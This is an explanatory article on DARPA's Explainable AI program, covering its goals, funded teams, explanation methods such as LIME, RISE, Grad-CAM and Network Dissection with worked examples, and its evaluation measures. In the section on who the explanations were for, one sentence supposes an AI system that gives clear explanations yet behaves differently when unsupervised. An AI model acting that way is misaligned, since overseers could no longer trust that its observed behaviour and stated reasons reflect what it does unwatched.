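# DARPA's Explainable AI Program and Its Legacy for Interpretability Research

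## What DARPA asked for and why

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program was a research effort of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense. DARPA formulated the program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the software toolkit that came out of it. Under its manager, David Gunning, the program funded university and industry teams to build machine-learning systems that could give users reasons for their outputs, so that a military analyst or operator would know when to rely on the system and when to overrule it. In lower case, "explainable AI" means the wider research field, which overlaps with interpretability, the research that makes an AI system's behavior or inner workings understandable to people.

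### Why a learned model is hard to read

In machine learning, a programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a model's numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, rather than writing down each step as in ordinary software. The finished model consists of the adjusted numbers.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of briefing slides, gives the example of a photograph that a model labels as a cat with probability 0.93. Many image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the previous layer and outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where w₁, w₂ and so on are weights, b is a constant and f is a simple function. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on examples with known answers. Deep learning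 uses neural networks with many layers.

Gunning's slides showed first-layer units that respond to simple shapes, later units that respond to more complex structures, and units near the output that respond to abstract concepts. This picture is roughly right, but nobody assigns the units those roles. A person can see every weight in a large network and still not know why it classified a photograph as a cat, because no single number represents whiskers and the answer depends on a great many small multiplications at once.

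A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions in an environment, often a simulation, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. When the policy is a neural network, the agent is as opaque as the classifier. An action can also be hard to explain because the reason for it may be a reward that arrives many steps later. If a drone turns away from its route, an observer cannot tell from the turn alone whether it is saving battery for the return leg or repeating a useless habit it learned in the simulator.

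In its 2016 solicitation for research bids, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA attributed this opacity partly to AI's success, because the methods that worked best built their own internal representations of the world. DARPA described an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests that a person can follow, at the explainable end. Gunning (2016) drew this tension as a chart in his slides for a bidders' meeting, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He marked the explainability axis "notional", and the chart plots no measurements. The program therefore assumed a trade-off that DARPA had not itself tested.

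### What expert systems could explain

Programs that explain their conclusions are much older than deep learning. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned with rules that people had written, of the form "if these findings hold, conclude this". One of the best known, MYCIN, helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs for patients with meningitis or bacteria in the blood. A doctor could ask how the program had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had used. When MYCIN requested information, the doctor could type WHY to see which rule needed it. Typing WHY repeatedly moved up the chain of reasoning one step at a time, to the topmost goal.

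The builders wanted people to accept their programs, and DARPA later had much the same practical motive. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

DARPA did not want to go back to such rule-based systems. It wrote that they had proved too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world, and that the learned models that replaced them had no readable rules to trace. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) added that explanations that only summarized a system's inner workings had not given users the understanding they needed.

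People who worked on MYCIN had run into this decades earlier. When they reused its explanation facility in a tutoring program, GUIDON, they were surprised by how little it helped students. A trace showed which rule the program had applied, but not why anyone should believe the rule. One of those researchers, William Clancey, later helped to write the XAI program's literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman et al., 2019), which classifies rule-based programs as the first generation of explainable AI.

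Rule traces in older systems recorded the computation exactly, but they still did not explain enough to users. So even a method that perfectly described a neural network's internal computation would not, alone, have given DARPA what it wanted.

### The analyst and the operator

DARPA based its military case on two kinds of user. One is an intelligence analyst with more video, imagery and other data than she could ever look through. Algorithms flag items for her, and she decides which deserve more resources and which to use as evidence in her analysis. According to DARPA, she must weed out frequent false alarms, notice when the algorithms' models drift, and spend time judging whether each item supports or contradicts the hypotheses she is evaluating. DARPA expected effective explanations to help greatly with all of this, but it offered no evidence from analysts' work.

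Gunning had heard about the problem from analysts. In a 2019 TechTalks interview, *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, he recalled one who had to put her name on any recommendation that went forward. If it was wrong, she would be blamed rather than the algorithm. A single complaint retold by the program's manager is weak evidence of a general need, but it shows that she needed an explanation that gave her grounds she could defend as her own.

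The other person is an operator of autonomous systems. DARPA pictured test pilots and test operators who try out a new system and decide how and when to use it. Conditions in the field often differ from the design specifications, and commanders find missions for a machine that its designers never planned for. In Gunning's example, the system flies simulated missions and explains its behavior in an after-action review, and the operator then decides which future tasks to delegate to it. Gunning and Aha gave a simpler example, in which someone sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to understand its decision-making to use it properly next time.

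This half of the case relied on a forecast. Gunning told TechTalks that autonomous systems trained by deep learning were "not quite out on the field yet", but that DARPA was anticipating the day they would be.

The interview appeared after Google employees protested their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI to detect objects in video and images. Gunning said lethal autonomous weapons were a separate policy question that DARPA did not get involved in, and he asked people to assume non-lethal uses. He also said more explainable systems would be more useful to the military. But explanation methods are not restricted to non-lethal tasks, since whatever helps an operator decide to delegate a search will also help her with other missions.

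### A definition and six questions

Gunning and Aha reported DARPA's definition. Explainable AI means AI systems that can give a human user the rationale for what they do, describe where they are strong and weak, and convey how they will behave in future. Gunning's slides turned this into six things a user should be able to ask of a system:

- why it did what it did
- why it did not do something else
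- when it succeeds
- when it fails
- when the user can trust it
- how to correct an error

These questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a classifier flags a video clip of two trucks being loaded. To answer "why", a system might highlight the part of the picture that most influenced its decision. To answer "when do you fail", it would have to convey something about clips it has not yet processed, for instance that it mistakes buses for trucks at dusk. Researchers call an account of a single decision a local explanation and an account of the model's general logic a global one. Gunning told TechTalks that some of the program's systems would offer only local explanations, but in a way that let users build a mental model of how the system works. Users of those systems would have to infer the general logic themselves.

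DARPA expected least from error correction. Gunning qualified it with "perhaps" in 2016, and DARPA warned that most machine-learning techniques at the time would not be able to do it.

The question about trust was the most important to the program's stated goal, which was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. By that standard, an explanation that makes an analyst more confident in a false alarm is harmful, even if she finds it clear.

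DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent". Gunning and Aha wrote that the name reflected an interest in the human psychology of explanation and in using effective explanations to make systems understandable. Each developer team therefore had to deliver an explainable model and an explanation interface, which presents the model's reasons to a person. In the cat example, the improved system would report that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and show a picture of an identifying feature.

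A user may find that answer satisfying even if fur, whiskers and claws did not produce the classifier's score. DARPA allowed for such explanations. The techniques it invited in 2016 included some that would use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a model's behavior. The measures of explanation effectiveness in Gunning's slides covered the user's satisfaction, understanding, performance, trust and ability to find and correct mistakes, but not how well the explanation matched the model's computation.

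### Who the explanations were for

Gunning told TechTalks that the program decided early to focus on users with no expertise in machine learning. Others were already building tools to help developers look inside their own networks, and he was glad to have left that work to them.

What counts as a good explanation depends on who will use it. A developer wants to find and fix faults in the model. An auditor wants to judge from outside whether anyone should use the system at all. An analyst with a queue of flagged clips wants to know whether to trust each flag. DARPA's test operator is closest to an auditor, since her findings shape how others will use the machine, but DARPA was most interested in giving her explanations of higher-level decisions relevant to her missions, and much less in explaining low-level motor control.

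Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, even when nobody is watching. A system can serve its users well and give explanations they find clear but still be misaligned, for example if it behaves differently when unsupervised.

DARPA worked on a related problem in another project, Assured Autonomy, which Gunning described to TechTalks as work on keeping the behavior of AI systems within specific bounds.

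### Teams, phases and money

DARPA published the solicitation on August 10, 2016, briefed prospective bidders the next day and took proposals until November 1. Work started in May 2017 with eleven developer teams, each working on one or both of two challenge areas, data analytics and autonomy. Data analytics represented the problem an analyst faces and mostly involved classifiers, while autonomy represented the problem an operator faces and mostly involved reinforcement learning. Gunning and Aha listed the teams and their initial test problems.

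| Challenge area | Lead organizations | Some early test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Both | UC Berkeley, Charles River Analytics, UCLA | Simulated driving, the strategy game StarCraft II, pedestrian detection |
| Autonomy only | Oregon State, Palo Alto Research Center, Carnegie Mellon | Strategy games, simulated unmanned aircraft, mobile service robots |
| Data analytics only | SRI International, Raytheon BBN, UT Dallas, Texas A&M, Rutgers | Questions about images and video, activities in cooking scenes, news and social media posts |

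A twelfth team, led by the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida with researchers from the firm MacroCognition and Michigan Technological University, reviewed what psychologists and philosophers knew about explanation and advised the other teams, but built no AI system itself. Under the solicitation, the team had a year to summarize the theories and two years to turn them into a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. DARPA gave the job of evaluator to the Naval Research Laboratory, a government body independent of the developers, without putting it out to bid.

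During the 18-month first phase, each team demonstrated its system on problems it chose itself. For the 30-month second phase, DARPA planned to test the systems on common problems. In the 2019 interview, Gunning still expected to consolidate the teams' tasks into four or five shared ones.

In 2016, before DARPA made any awards, Gunning told bidders to expect 8 to 12 developer teams at about $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. These were planning figures, not actual spending.

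DARPA's official web page for the program, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes the final product as a library of machine-learning and interface software modules that developers could refine for defense or commercial use. DARPA let the teams choose how the modules would produce explanations. It gave three strategies as examples: altering deep networks, learning more readable kinds of model, and approximating a black-box model from the outside. Teams could combine these or propose something else.

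## Three ways to produce an explanation

DARPA had three strategies for producing explanations. Deep explanation alters a deep network so that it learns features people can recognize or produces explanations along with its answers. Interpretable models have a structure that a person can read. Model induction infers a simpler model from experiments on a black box.

The headings overlap. Gunning's slides from November 2017 list Charles River Analytics under deep explanation on one page and under model induction on another. The headings also don't show whether an explanation describes the model from outside or is part of how the model works, which a user needs to know before relying on the explanation.

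### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

A post-hoc method explains a model's output after the model has been trained. An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can follow its actual computation. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) points out that expert systems such as MYCIN were inherently interpretable because the rules that led to a conclusion also explained it. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can be wrong even when the model works well.

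Even a little complexity can make a model hard to follow. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts an apartment's rent as 2.1x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 500, where x₁ is the area and x₂ the number of bedrooms. It is easy to see from this formula that a larger apartment costs more. The paper's second model first computes two intermediate values, z₁ = 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 232 and z₂ = 1.4x₁ + 2.8x₂ − 500, and then predicts the rent as 0.2z₁ − 0.4z₂ − 125. This simplifies to −0.48x₁ − 0.96x₂ + 28.6, so the predicted rent falls as the apartment gets bigger. Few people would spot that from the three formulas, and a deep network can have millions of intermediate values.

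This section compares the methods using one photograph of a delivery truck backed up to a loading dock. An image classifier labels it "truck" with a score of 0.92. Its user wants to know whether the classifier is responding to the truck, the dock or both. All the numbers in this example are invented.

### Model induction: LIME

DARPA's example of model induction was LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), six months before DARPA published its solicitation. The XAI program took LIME as a starting point but did not fund it, although some of LIME's funding came through a research center that DARPA co-sponsored.

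A deep network's behavior across all possible images is far too complicated for a short summary. LIME relies on the assumption that the behavior is simpler close to any one image, much as a small piece of a curve looks straight. For an image classifier f and a photograph x, it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighboring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the photograph, gray out a random selection of patches in each copy z, and record the classifier's score f(z). Describe each copy by a list z′ of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a patch is visible.
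3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … that makes the weighted squared error, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², as small as possible.

The coefficients w₁, w₂ and so on are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the general objective as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

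Here G is a family of readable models, L is the error of g near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The penalty rules out any linear model with more than K nonzero coefficients, because nobody can understand one with thousands of terms. For one photograph, K was 10.

Suppose the truck photograph has only two patches, the truck and the dock, so there are four versions to try. Each patch that LIME grays out halves a version's weight, and the linear model includes a constant term.

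| Version of the photograph | Classifier's score f | Weight π | Fitted score g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.92 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Dock grayed out | 0.60 | 1/2 | 0.64 |
| Truck grayed out | 0.24 | 1/2 | 0.28 |
| Both grayed out | 0.10 | 1/4 | 0.02 |

The best fit is g = 0.02 + 0.62 × truck + 0.26 × dock. The truck accounts for most of the score, but the dock also raises it, so an analyst might reasonably worry about how the model scores trucks photographed away from a dock.

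The linear model does not fit the scores exactly. Starting from a fully gray picture, the truck alone raises the classifier's score by 0.50 and the dock alone by 0.14, but together they raise it by 0.82, more than the sum of 0.64. The model has no term for this combined effect, so the extra 0.18 is spread over its other terms in a way that depends on the weights. If all four versions of the picture counted equally, the coefficients would be 0.59 for the truck and 0.23 for the dock. The weights depend on σ, which the user of LIME chooses, so the explanation depends on that choice as well as on the classifier.

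A real photograph has dozens of patches and too many possible versions to try them all, so LIME samples some at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to the resulting noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treated the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME was also slow for images, taking around ten minutes in 2016 to explain one prediction by Google's Inception network.

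Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. A classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro" responds to a property of the whole image, which no list of patches can express. And if the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the photograph, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well g fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result.

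LIME works on text too, with words in place of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Unlike the accuracy figure, the explanation showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

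Each of these explanations covers a single prediction. To help people judge a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME, which selects explanations to show them. It gives each word an importance that grows with the number of predictions the word helps to explain. It then picks examples one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most importance not yet covered, until it reaches the number the user is willing to inspect. This greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues left the procedure for images to future work, since a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

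### RISE

RISE, or Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, also needs only a model's inputs and outputs. The XAI program partly funded this work by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) at Boston University, a member of the Berkeley team. They objected that the boundaries of LIME's patches may not match the regions that affect the classifier's output, so RISE scores every pixel. A set of scores meant to show how much each part of an input contributed to the output is called a feature attribution. When drawn over an image, it is called a saliency map.

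The value of a pixel λ in an image I is

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

M is a random mask of zeros and ones, and I ⊙ M is the image multiplied by the mask pixel by pixel, which turns the hidden parts black. The formula gives the average score over all masked images in which pixel λ stays visible. In practice RISE estimates it from N masks:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

The method weights each mask by the score its masked image received, then divides by the average mask value E[M] to correct for how often each pixel is visible.

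Petsiuk and colleagues drew masks on a grid of 7 × 7 cells, keeping each cell with probability one half. They then enlarged each mask smoothly and shifted it by a random amount to fit an image of 224 × 224 pixels. They didn't mask single pixels because that would create too many combinations to sample, and tiny scattered changes can swing a classifier's score for no visible reason. They used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another.

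The four versions of the truck photograph illustrate the calculation, if blacking out a patch has the same effect as graying it out. The truck is visible in two versions, which score 0.92 and 0.60, so its value is their average, 0.76. The dock is visible in two versions that score 0.92 and 0.24, so its value is 0.58.

The dock's 0.58 from RISE and 0.26 from LIME measure different things. LIME estimates how much a patch changes the score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes RISE's value as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. A strip of sky with no effect would therefore still get about 0.47, the average over all four versions. Only the differences within a RISE map are informative, so 0.58 does not mean the dock strongly supports the prediction.

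Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE on a photograph of several sheep in which a standard network had also detected a cow. The saliency map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. They guessed, plausibly, that the training data had contained few black sheep. The map showed where the evidence for "cow" was, but not why the network treated it as evidence.

RISE has to run the model thousands of times for every picture, and its maps are sometimes noisy. But it works on any vision model, so it still appears in recent surveys such as *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), which covers explanation methods for object detectors.

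### Deep explanation: Grad-CAM

A method with access to a network's internal values can use a single pass through the network instead of thousands of altered pictures. One such method is Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues published in *Grad-CAM* (2016), before the program began. Two of them, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, then joined Raytheon BBN's XAI team, which included Grad-CAM in its system.

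Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter k produces an activation map Aᵏ, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each location. Filters in the last convolutional layer respond to complex features such as parts of objects, and their maps still show roughly where those features are.

The method first works out how much each filter matters for a class, such as "truck", whose score is y:

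αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is the rate at which the score changes when the filter's response at position (i, j) rises slightly. Averaging over all Z positions gives one weight per filter. The saliency map is then a weighted sum of the activation maps,

L = ReLU( Σ αₖAᵏ )

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that only regions counting in favor of the class remain.

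For example, a tiny network might have two filters that each produce a 2 × 2 grid. One filter responds to wheels, with values of 1 and 0 in the top row and 4 and 2 in the bottom row, and its weight is 0.5. The other responds to sky, with 3 and 2 on top and 1 and 0 below, and its weight is −0.2. The weighted sum is −0.1 and −0.4 on top, and 1.8 and 1.0 below. ReLU sets the negative values in the top row to zero. Stretched over the photograph, the resulting map most strongly highlights the lower left corner, where the wheels are.

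The maps were coarse because the grid was only 14 × 14 on the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most. But Grad-CAM needs no retraining, so it is post-hoc, even though the program used it as part of a deep-explanation system. Its predecessor, CAM, only worked on networks with a particular final layer. Grad-CAM is also local in a narrower sense than LIME, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while LIME makes large ones, such as hiding half a truck.

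A user can request a map for any class. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each cover the matching animal. Reversing the sign of the gradients highlights regions that count against a class, which partly answers DARPA's question of why the system did not do something else.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The maps centered on faces and hairstyles, and in the training set, men appeared in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images. After they added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

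In another demonstration, they imperceptibly altered a picture of a dog and a cat so that the network labeled it "airliner" with near certainty and gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for the dog still covered the dog. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a neat map over an object is no evidence that the network's final answer reflects that object.

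### Network Dissection

Someone looking at a saliency map has to work out what is in the highlighted region. *Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT, introduced a method that labels parts of the network instead. It came out the month before work on the XAI program started. One of the colleagues, Antonio Torralba, was on Raytheon BBN's team, which made labeling neurons part of its plan.

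The method compares each unit, meaning one filter of a convolutional network, with a set of images in which people have marked 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, it finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at just 0.5% of all locations in the image set. In every image, the region above that level becomes the unit's mask M. The method then measures how well the mask matches the region L that people marked for a concept:

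IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the total area that the two regions share across all the relevant images, divided by the total area that either region covers. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose one unit's masks cover 50,000 pixels in total, the regions marked "wheel" cover 70,000, and the two overlap on 20,000. The union is 50,000 + 70,000 − 20,000 = 100,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.20. If the same unit overlaps on 10,000 pixels with "road", which covers 400,000, the IoU is 10,000 / 440,000, or about 0.02, so the method would label the unit "wheel".

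Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04, which is a low bar. If a unit's masks cover 50,000 pixels and wheels cover 54,000, an overlap of just 4,000 pixels puts the unit right at the cutoff for a wheel detector, even though 92% of the area that excites it is not wheel. A label also has to come from the list of marked concepts, so a unit that responds to something missing from the list gets either no label or a loosely related one. People described one unit as responding to horizontal lines, but the method labeled it "crosswalk". On one network, human raters found the labels descriptive for 37% of the readable units in the first layer and 71% in the fifth.

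Bau and colleagues also tested whether it made sense to label individual units. They rotated a layer of 256 units so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A network could make the same classifications from the rotated layer, but 80% fewer distinct concepts matched a unit. So single units in that layer were more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures. The experiment does not show that every concept has its own unit, and Bau and colleagues expected some concepts to be spread across several.

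Unlike a saliency map, the labels describe the network in general, not its response to one photograph. To connect them to the truck, someone has to check which labeled units were active and how much they contributed to the answer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, used labeled units to explain individual predictions in this way. Raytheon BBN wanted to turn the result into sentences, such as one explaining that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.

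### Networks that write their reasons

A second network can also learn to write explanations as sentences. In an example from Gunning's slides, a system identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker because the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown.

Such systems build on image captioning. One network converts the picture into a list of numbers. Another then writes a sentence one word at a time, using the probability

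P(wₖ | I, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

of each possible next word wₖ, given the image I and the words so far. A captioning system learns from pictures with human descriptions. To write justifications, the network learns from pictures paired with reasons that people wrote for the label. Training adjusts it until its sentences resemble theirs.

Gunning and Aha noted that a second network could do this without anyone identifying which features the original network used. This makes the approach convenient, but it is also the main reason to doubt it. If people always mention wheels and a cargo box when they explain why something is a truck, the second network will learn to mention them too. It could do so for the photograph at the loading dock even if the classifier relied on the dock.

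Petsiuk and colleagues made this distinction within the program's own research. They used "third-person" for justifications from an extra model trained on human reasons, and said such justifications do not describe the original model with high fidelity. They counted RISE as "first-person" because its evidence comes from the model it explains. By this standard, the bicycle sentence that Raytheon BBN planned would be closer to first-person, since it would mention wheels and handlebars based on neurons active during the decision. Both kinds of system could print the same sentence, and a user could not tell from it which kind had produced it.

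Deep explanation could also be built into a model rather than added post hoc. Berkeley's team also worked on neural module networks, which split a question about an image into smaller problems. To answer whether a truck is at a dock, such a network might use one module to find trucks, another to find docks and a third to check their positions. A person can inspect the intermediate results, which are steps in the actual computation, but each module is still a neural network inside.

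### Models with a readable structure

UCLA's team took the interpretable-models strategy further with And-Or graphs, which describe a category by its parts and the forms they can take. An And node lists things that must occur together, such as a truck's cab, cargo body and wheels. An Or node lists alternatives, so the cargo body may be a box, a flatbed or a tank. A stochastic And-Or graph also has a probability for each alternative.

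To classify the photograph, the system searches for the combination of parts that best fits the picture. The result is a parse graph that records the system's choices, such as a cab on the left, a box body behind it and three visible wheels. The parse graph is both the answer and the reason for it, so if the system mistook a dumpster for the cab, a user can see the error there. UCLA extended the graphs to events over time and to cause and effect, so a system could also describe what would have happened if it had acted differently.

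The system still had to find cabs and wheels in raw pixels, and Gunning and Aha reported that UCLA's parse graphs relied on features from deep networks. The model was therefore inherently interpretable only down to the level of object parts. If it mistook a dumpster for a cab, the graph would show the mistake but not why the system made it.

The University of Texas at Dallas used tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees and several kinds of structured probability model. Their restricted structure makes it fast to calculate how likely one thing is given several others, which can take impractically long in an unrestricted probability model. A user could ask for the probability that a video shows loading, given an open truck, two people and a stack of boxes, then remove the boxes and ask again. Both answers would come from the same model that made the prediction.

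Dallas tested its system on videos of cooking and laboratory work. The interface let users add background knowledge and correct the model. Gunning's slides had listed this kind of error correction as "extra credit". Correction is much easier when the model has parts that a person can recognize and change.

A system can include a readable model without being inherently interpretable. Texas A&M used "mimic learning", in which a deep network makes the predictions and a simpler model, trained to imitate it, supplies the explanations. Even if the simpler model is easy to understand, it explains the network post hoc, as does the linear model that LIME fits.

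### Explaining with examples

Rutgers University's approach, Bayesian teaching, explains a model by showing a few well-chosen examples from its data. In Gunning's slides, a system labels a face "angry" because it resembles one group of pictures and differs from another. The approach does not fit neatly under any of the three strategies, although Gunning listed it as model induction.

The examples are not simply the nearest matches. The method treats explanation as teaching and uses a mathematical model of a learner. According to Bayes' rule, after seeing some examples the learner believes a hypothesis h with probability

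P(h | examples) ∝ P(examples | h) × P(h)

where P(h) is the learner's belief beforehand. The method searches for a small set of examples that would lead this learner to the conclusion that the model reached.

In the truck example, a learner might think it equally likely that the classifier applies "truck" to vehicles with a cargo body or to anything parked at a loading dock. Another photograph of a truck at a dock fits both ideas equally well, so it would leave the learner at 50%. The classifier might label a truck on an open highway "truck" with probability 0.9 under the first idea and 0.1 under the second. Seeing that photograph with the label "truck" would raise the learner's belief in the first idea to 90%, so if that idea is right, the method would choose the highway photograph.

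This post-hoc method requires access to the data and the model's probabilities. It selects the examples that would best teach a learner the model's conclusion, which may not be the examples that led the model to that conclusion during training. Carnegie Mellon's team instead worked on methods for identifying which training data most influenced an agent's behavior. Both kinds of explanation would look to the user like a handful of pictures, so they are easy to confuse. Their usefulness also depends on how closely the user resembles the learner assumed in the mathematics.

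### Causal models of an agent's choices

Charles River Analytics built separate models of what causes an AI system to act as it does. The team wanted to give counterfactual explanations, which describe what the system would have done if something had been different. In principle, one can easily find this out by changing the input and running the system again, but Druce and colleagues explained that people think about changes to objects, while the system receives pixels. If a car's vision system misses a pedestrian, a helpful explanation might be that it would have detected her in brighter clothing. Changing pixels directly and then drawing conclusions about clothing can be misleading.

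The team therefore chose variables that made sense to people, such as the number of enemies in part of a game map or the health of a unit. They changed one variable at a time in the simulated environment, recorded the agent's actions, and fit a causal model with the variables as inputs and the actions as outputs. A user could then see, for instance, that an agent in StarCraft II attacked a location because of the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the health of its marines.

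For the truck example, the team would need a way to generate scenes, such as rendering the same 100 trucks at loading docks and on open roads. If the classifier labels 90 of the dock scenes and 60 of the road scenes "truck", the dock raises the rate of "truck" labels by 30 percentage points. Comparing ordinary photographs would not establish this, because trucks at docks may also be larger or closer to the camera. Unlike LIME, this method compares the dock with a realistic alternative instead of a gray patch.

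The method is post-hoc and depends on an environment that researchers can alter. It also needs an agent that behaves consistently, as Druce and colleagues learned from an agent they had trained to play the Atari game Amidar. They hoped for explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy", but removing the enemy did not change the agent's behavior in any consistent way. After much debugging of their method, they tested the agent with fewer enemies and with parts of the board already visited, and its score fell sharply. The agent had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met, so there was no general reason behind those moves for a causal model to find.

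Even with a consistent agent, many changes can alter a decision, and someone must choose which to mention. Druce and colleagues borrowed an example from philosophers in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people mention only the gardener. Automating that judgment was still an open problem when the program ended.

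### Different answers for the same photograph

The table shows what each method might report about the truck at the loading dock.

| Method | Possible answer | What it needs | Post-hoc? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Truck 0.62, dock 0.26 | Inputs and outputs | Yes |
| RISE | A map that is brightest on the truck and dimmer on the dock | Inputs and outputs, with thousands of runs | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | A coarse map centered on the wheels | Activations and gradients | Yes |
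| Network Dissection | Units labeled "wheel" were strongly active | Activations and images with marked concepts | Yes |
| Written justification | "It has large wheels and a cargo box" | The image or the network's features, and reasons written by people | Usually |
| And-Or graph | A cab, a box body and three wheels, with their positions | A new model in place of the classifier | No, down to the level of parts |
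| Bayesian teaching | A few labeled photographs, including a truck on a highway | Data and the model's probabilities | Yes |
| Causal model | On an open road, the "truck" rate falls from 90% to 60% | Scenes that researchers can alter | Yes |

An analyst who saw only the written justification would have no reason to suspect that the classifier relied on the dock. LIME or the causal model would alert her to that possibility, and she might then check the classifier on trucks in other places. The Grad-CAM map could mislead her in either direction, since it could highlight the wheels even if the classifier would have failed without the dock. She would probably find the written justification easiest to use, but of all the post-hoc answers in the table, it has the weakest connection to what the classifier computed.

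## What the program measured, found and delivered

DARPA wanted experiments with people to show that its teams' explanations worked. Gunning and Aha wrote that the real test was how much explanations helped users, though an automatic score for explainability would be convenient. The IHMC team worked out what to measure. The Naval Research Laboratory, as evaluator, then had to turn the measures into experiments that suited eleven teams with very different systems.

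### IHMC's model of a good explanation

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues described IHMC's model and argued that whether a statement explains anything depends on what the listener already knows and is trying to do.

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that a good and satisfying explanation helps the user form an accurate mental model, her own picture of how the system works. This mental model would then help her perform well and trust the system appropriately. Because these links were hypotheses, each step needed its own measure. The table applies the measures to the truck classifier from the previous section.

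| Measure | How a researcher might test it |
|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Independent researchers check the explanation against a list of criteria, such as clarity and precision |
| User satisfaction | The analyst rates how well she feels she understands the classifier |
| Mental model | She predicts how the classifier will label a truck on an open road |
| Task performance | The researcher counts how many clips she sorts correctly with the classifier's help |
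| Appropriate trust | The researcher checks whether she accepts its correct labels and overrides its wrong ones |

To measure satisfaction, the team wrote nine statements about an explanation, such as that it had enough detail or was useful to the user's goals. At a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people judged whether each statement was essential. Most were researchers, and only one identified as a test pilot, the kind of user DARPA had in mind.

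Hoffman and colleagues then checked whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at IHMC rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00, a difference the team called marginally significant. They concluded that the scale was valid. But the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The raters may have marked them down for the sparseness and irrelevant details without noticing the false statements, so the test does not show how the scale would treat a fluent explanation that is false.

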